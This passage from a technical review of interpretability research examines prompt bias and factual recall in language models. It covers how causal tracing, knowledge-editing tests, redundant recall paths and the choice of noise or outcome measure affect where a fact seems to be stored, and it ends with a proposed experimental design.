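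Those low rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers scored the two cities after the false statement, using five wordings. Qwen3-14B scored the memorised capital higher in 0.0% of prompts with the original question-and-answer format, 71.0% with "The capital of Poland is", and 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The largest difference between wordings was 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models and 90 points in Pythia-12B.

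This resembles prompt preference, but the wordings aren't fully equivalent. "Of course" appeals to common knowledge, while "I learned that", another of the five, could refer to the sentence just before it. A model that used these hints would have a good reason to change its answer. Even so, a rate measured with one wording is weak evidence of whether a model generally relies on memory or on context.

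Replacing the false statement with a fluent passage that supported it raised the share of stated answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question had mixed effects. It raised the share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b but lowered it by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model.

Adding "not" to the prompt helps to distinguish copying from use of the context. With a prompt stating that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-160M still preferred the city named in the prompt in 97% of cases, compared with 96% without "not". In Pythia-12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%. The small model was evidently repeating the name despite the negation, which the large model partly took into account.

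These results are all behavioural, so they don't locate the cause inside the network. Fouilhé and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare the two cities' log-probabilities after each layer. In every family, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. This analysis changes no activations, so it shows where a preference becomes readable but not which components produce it. The researchers think this agrees with causal tracing, but tracing also revealed an earlier site at the subject, whose influence the lens could easily miss.

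### Facts asked indirectly

Context can also interfere with recall without offering a wrong answer. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) embedded 1,742 facts in short scenarios. Instead of asking for a country's official language, for example, they described someone travelling there on business and asked which language to use on government forms. "Mediated" here means "asked indirectly", and the study doesn't measure an effect through an internal mediator.

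Nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, tested in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, were generally less accurate when a scenario posed a question indirectly than when the question was asked directly. Accuracy fell most for capitals, native languages and headquarters. It barely fell for continents, which have few possible answers, and it rose for some questions about manufacturers. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy, but this pattern was less consistent in Qwen. Because the scenarios also reworded the questions, the whole loss can't be attributed to indirectness.

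The traveller in these scenarios usually had an invented name that did not appear in any of the text collections the researchers searched. Using common real names instead had no consistent effect. In English prompts, each model's accuracy varied by at most 1.1 points across English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names.

This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence on name cues, since these names belong to bystanders, not to the subject of the fact. The names could also change which wrong answers the model gives, even though its accuracy is stable. For example, a Japanese traveller's name might make "Japanese" a more common wrong answer about official languages. Comparing the wrong answers given with each group of names would show whether this happens.

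## How far a located effect can be trusted

Researchers have linked layers and heads to factual recall mostly through experiments with one wording per fact, one way of corrupting the input and one outcome measure. Changing any of these can move the traced site or make its effect much weaker. They have also tested whether a traced site predicts where an edit will work, and whether the model has other routes to the same answer.

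### Tracing one fact under several wordings

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced facts in GPT-2 XL with differently worded prompts, and the layer that causal tracing pointed to changed with the wording. For the answer "Paris", it was layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For "Seattle", it was layer 18 with "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown".

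These are a few examples meant to demonstrate a software tool, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs proper study. They also found that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, so they object specifically to naming a single layer.

Two of the Paris prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its clean hidden states at the name are identical in both prompts, but the traced layer is 16 for one and 20 for the other. If both peaks are at the name, the difference must come from how the model uses those states at later words, or from the random noise. The traced layer therefore can't be a property of the stored fact alone.

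The Seattle prompts also contain a possible case of prompt bias. With both wordings that end in "downtown", the logit lens already ranked "Seattle" among the top ten words at layer 2 or 3, long before the traced layer. "Seattle" didn't appear this early when "downtown" came before the name. Benz and colleagues suspect a direct association between "downtown" and "Seattle". They didn't try the prompt without the Space Needle, which would show whether the association depends on the subject.

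For factual recall, the larger paraphrase samples come from a different method, which identifies knowledge neurons. Chen and colleagues compared these neurons across paraphrases, using a threshold fitted to the data, and classed 70% of facts as inconsistent in both Llama models and 53% in GPT-2. These results concern individual neurons, and a region of layers could stay the same across paraphrases while the neurons within it change.

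Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of *circuits*, which are sets of connections between components that together produce a behaviour. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks unrelated to factual recall. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts but only 0.56 when they resampled them at random with replacement.

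The results suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording, but the exact connections depend on the sample. This is some defence against the paraphrase objection, but the two averages cover different tasks because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

Part of the instability arises because effects vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact indirect effect was often about half its mean. An average over 1,000 prompts would still be precise, so this variation is mainly a problem for claims based on a single fact. But most circuit searches use faster approximations, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. These searches keep only connections that score above a cut-off, so a small change in score can add or remove a connection.

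Other work suggests that some of the variation is systematic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a finding that the circuits of individual prompts cluster into recurring "prompt families". Neither result is about factual recall, but if similar patterns hold there, averaging traces over paraphrases would hide the differences between templates that a study of prompt bias needs to measure, and could produce a map that fits none of the paraphrases.

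The broad region has held up better than the exact layer. Park and Jo checked their causal traces with a separate gradient-based method, which identified the same tokens and layers.

### Does the traced layer predict where an edit works?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that layer should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They restored the MLP outputs of five layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers, for example to make GPT-J place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

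$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

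ROME's scores vary little, though. The average was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. Other editing methods and goals provide a fairer test. Across all the combinations that Hase and colleagues tried, including erasing and strengthening facts, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

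The clearest link appeared in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the researchers trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing explained an extra 3% of the variation in this task, which was statistically significant but of little use for choosing a layer.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing test different things, and don't conclude that the traces are wrong. A trace measures where the hidden states contain information about the subject that affects the answer, while an edit tests where changing the weights can alter that answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at layer 6 could override what layers 16–20 contribute. Tracing also drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens.

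In one example from Benz and colleagues, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer without reproducing the usual sequence of processing. In the unedited model, "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top word for Elon Musk's birthplace at about layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24.

Successful edits therefore support the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues less than they seemed to, though they don't contradict it. The same limit would apply to prompt bias. If changing the weights in layer 20 stopped a birthplace template from favouring London, that would show layer 20 can counteract the bias, but the bias could have entered elsewhere.

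### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They applied two kinds of patching to two models, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts with correct single-token answers for each model.

The first intervention, *lock*, copies the subject's hidden state from one layer into all later layers, so the subject gets no further processing. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers looked for the earliest layer they could copy from and still get "German".

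The other intervention, *isolate*, tests whether the model can skip layers before that point. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the researchers gave layer 4 its input vectors from the Merkel prompt and passed its output directly to layer 8. The layers in between received hidden states from the Gates prompt. If the model still answered "German", the researchers counted the skipped layers as unnecessary. They built each path one jump at a time, choosing the longest jump that preserved the answer.

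| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the input vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

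To find the alternative paths, the researchers repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early as the main one. They also joined the start of one path to the end of the other, which produced at least one more working path for about a third of the prompts in each model.

*Tracing Prompt Bias in the Factual Recall of Language Models by Causal Intervention* concludes that recall is redundant, distributed and non-contiguous. The evidence for redundancy is strong, and the search probably missed other paths because it was not exhaustive. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths are contiguous.

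The final state on a path was often not enough by itself to preserve the correct answer. When the researchers inserted it into the later layers but used the other subject's states in all earlier layers, Llama stopped giving the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Earlier layers on the path evidently also pass information about the subject to later words. A trace that restores one state at a time could easily miss an effect that is split across layers in this way.

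A path that works under intervention may play no part in ordinary recall. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative paths could be unused remnants of training. Where those paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same subject instead of another subject's states, the average end of the alternative path moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. The main paths hardly changed.

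The study doesn't examine prompt bias, but bias could affect its path lengths. A path counts as sufficient once the correct answer ranks first. If the template already favours "German", the model may need less information about Merkel to rank it first, so the path could be shorter. The second prompt must produce a different answer, which rules out templates that give the same answer for both names, but not templates with a weaker preference.

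### Restoring and corrupting measure different effects

Redundancy is one reason why restoring an activation can have a different effect from corrupting it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the difference. Write $Y$ with two subscripts, the first for the input and the second for the chosen activation, each either clean ($c$) or corrupted ($k$). Then

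$$\text{pure indirect effect}=Y_{kc}-Y_{kk},$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect}=Y_{cc}-Y_{ck}=\text{pure indirect effect}+\text{interaction},$$

$$\text{interaction}=Y_{cc}-Y_{kc}-Y_{ck}+Y_{kk}.$$

Restoring an activation measures the pure indirect effect, which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead use "natural" for the effect of corrupting an activation. The interaction is how much an activation's effect depends on whether the rest of the model has clean or corrupted input.

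The table applies this to the Conti example and to another invented activation that is useful only when other components are also working.

| | Conti example | Activation that needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Everything clean, $Y_{cc}$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Input corrupted, activation restored, $Y_{kc}$ | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Input clean, activation corrupted, $Y_{ck}$ | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Everything corrupted, $Y_{kk}$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
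| Pure indirect effect (restoring) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Natural indirect effect (corrupting) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Interaction | −0.15 | +0.38 |

The direct and indirect effects in the Conti example add up to more than the total effect because the interaction is −0.15. In the other column, corrupting the activation removes most of the answer's probability, but restoring it recovers almost none. A researcher who only restored activations would probably dismiss this one.

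Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying which of two people received something. They measured effects on the difference in score between the two names. One head in layer 9 ranked first by pure indirect effect, at 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduced its natural indirect effect to 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Nine heads that help detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers corrupted activations, but only one did when they restored them.

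How well the two rankings agree depends on how much the clean and corrupted prompts differ. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural. On the two-person task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the original names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names instead. The correlation was only 0.15 on the two-person task in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt.

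The mathematics gives a reason for this. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the activation when the input changes, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ the average curvature of the outcome as a function of the residual stream. If the outcome is smooth, then

$$\text{interaction}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the outcome responds linearly, which makes $\bar H$ zero. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger when the changes to the input are larger.

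None of these tasks is factual recall, so the consequences for causal tracing are an inference. Because causal tracing restores clean states, it measures pure indirect effects and can miss components whose effects depend on others being active. It also adds strong noise to the subject, which probably changes the activations a lot and so allows large interactions. The risk of missing components is probably greatest when researchers restore only the output of one MLP or attention sublayer, since restoring a whole hidden state also brings back everything the model had computed at that position up to that layer.

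The closest evidence from factual recall comes from Zhang and Nanda, who restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, either several layers together or one at a time. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the sum of the separate effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. This extra effect doesn't show that the layers jointly store the fact, because restoring them together may also keep corrupted information from re-entering between them.

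Measuring only the effect of corruption would not solve the problem, because it understates the importance of components that have substitutes. The sign of the interaction also doesn't identify the mechanism. In the two-person task, four heads had negative interactions and seemed to be backups for the main heads, but three of them had about the same effect after Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main heads.

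Removing a group of components can change the effect of those that remain. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it toward the wrong name when the circuit was disabled. Removing relation heads to test for prompt bias might change the effect of the remaining components in the same way, in which case a drop in bias would reflect both the removal and that change.

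### Noise, replacement names and the outcome measure

Zhang and Nanda found a much lower early peak with replacement names, but GPT-2 XL answers only 49% of their prompts correctly, so the result does not come only from facts the model recalls.

The two-person task in GPT-2 small gives the researchers better evidence of what noise does. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers replaced one name with the other, the heads kept this pattern with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the names, giving 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that guide these copying heads recovered a score difference of 1.04 in the run with the replaced name, but only 0.49 in the run with noise.

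Noise can disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information it uses, and restoring the right component may not repair the damage. But noise doesn't always exaggerate a site's effect. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement produced a sharper peak than noise did.

A replacement name also lets the experimenter choose what to vary. Replacing Conti with another Italian composer keeps much of the name cue, so the trace should mostly show what is specific to Conti. Using a Japanese composer changes both the name cue and the identity.

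Méloux and colleagues tested how noise strength affects circuits in GPT-2 small, using nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend testing a range of strengths because each one defines a different comparison.

The outcome measure affects which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, then divided the summed effect at the last token by the summed effect at the middle tokens.

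| How the subject was corrupted | Ratio using probability | Ratio using difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, and with effects measured by the difference in score, the middle subject tokens had a larger combined effect than the last one. The importance of the last subject token is one of the best-known results of causal tracing, but it seems to depend partly on measuring effects by probability. The same comparison in GPT-J also showed that the choice of measure matters.

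Measuring effects by probability has a particular drawback for studying prompt bias, because a probability can't fall below zero. Suppose that, after corruption, the correct answer "Florence" has a probability of 0.03. A component that favours London can then lower the probability of Florence by at most 0.03, however strong it is. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed a head that works against the correct name when they measured probability on the two-person task. The difference in score between Florence and London has no such lower limit.

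Measuring effects in probability can also create an interaction that is absent from the log-odds. Suppose an answer's log-odds are −2 in the corrupted run, and that one activation and the rest of the model each add 1.5 when clean. These effects add exactly, so the log-odds are 1 when both are clean. The probabilities are 0.12 with neither clean, 0.38 with only one clean and 0.73 with both, which implies an interaction of about 0.1.

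Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference in score between the right and wrong answers improves whenever the wrong answer's score falls, for whatever reason. A corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can narrow the gap and look like a recovery. They recommend checking the two scores separately.

### Designing a trace of prompt bias

To trace prompt bias, an experiment has to change the template between runs while keeping the subject and relation the same. It also has to measure the bias directly, for example as the score of London minus the score of Florence. The probability of the correct answer is not a suitable measure, because a bias toward London raises it for people born in London and lowers it for everyone else.

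Suppose template A favours London more than template B does, and the subject is "He" in both. The figures below are invented score differences.

| Run | London minus Florence |
|---|---|
| Template A | 1.5 |
| Template B | 0.3 |
| Template B, with one activation from A | 0.9 |
| Template A, with one activation from B | 1.0 |

The total effect of changing the template is 1.2. Inserting A's activation into B's run adds 0.6, and inserting B's activation into A's run removes 0.5, so the interaction is −0.1. The activation accounts for close to half of the difference by either measure. If the two figures were 0.6 and 0.05, reporting only one would be misleading.

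Templates differ in length, so many token positions in one prompt have no counterpart in the other. The last token is the easiest to compare, but a peak there is only weak evidence of where the bias began. Pairs of templates with the same number of tokens would allow comparison at earlier positions.

The experiment needs several kinds of subject:

| Subject | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
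| Several generic words, such as "He" and "She" | whether the result depends on the choice of dummy |
| Real people born in many different cities | whether the bias persists when the model has a name to use |
| Pairs of people with similar names but different birthplaces | whether the template changes the use of stored facts |
| Invented names from several languages | whether the template changes the use of name cues |

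*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* sorts cases by whether the model seems to recall the fact. Doing the same with the real subjects would avoid averaging over different processes. The experiment also needs held-out facts and random components as controls, as in the study of dates.

The results should include the total effect and each indirect effect, because a small total makes any percentage of it unreliable. Showing results for single layers next to those for windows of layers would reveal whether a peak depends on restoring several layers together. Researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling the facts and repeating the analysis, keeping all paraphrases of a fact together so that one fact doesn't count as several. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a result stable.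 The circuits in their own resampling test had an average overlap of 0.56, which would not meet that standard.

Even this design would miss a bias that both templates share. If A and B favour London equally, patching between them shows no difference. One could instead compare a birthplace template with one that asks for a city in a different relation, like the anti-patterns of Elazar and colleagues. But the correct answers may then differ too, since a likely birthplace may be a less likely answer to the other question. To separate bias from this legitimate difference, researchers would need a standard for how often an unbiased model should answer "London" when it knows nothing about the person.
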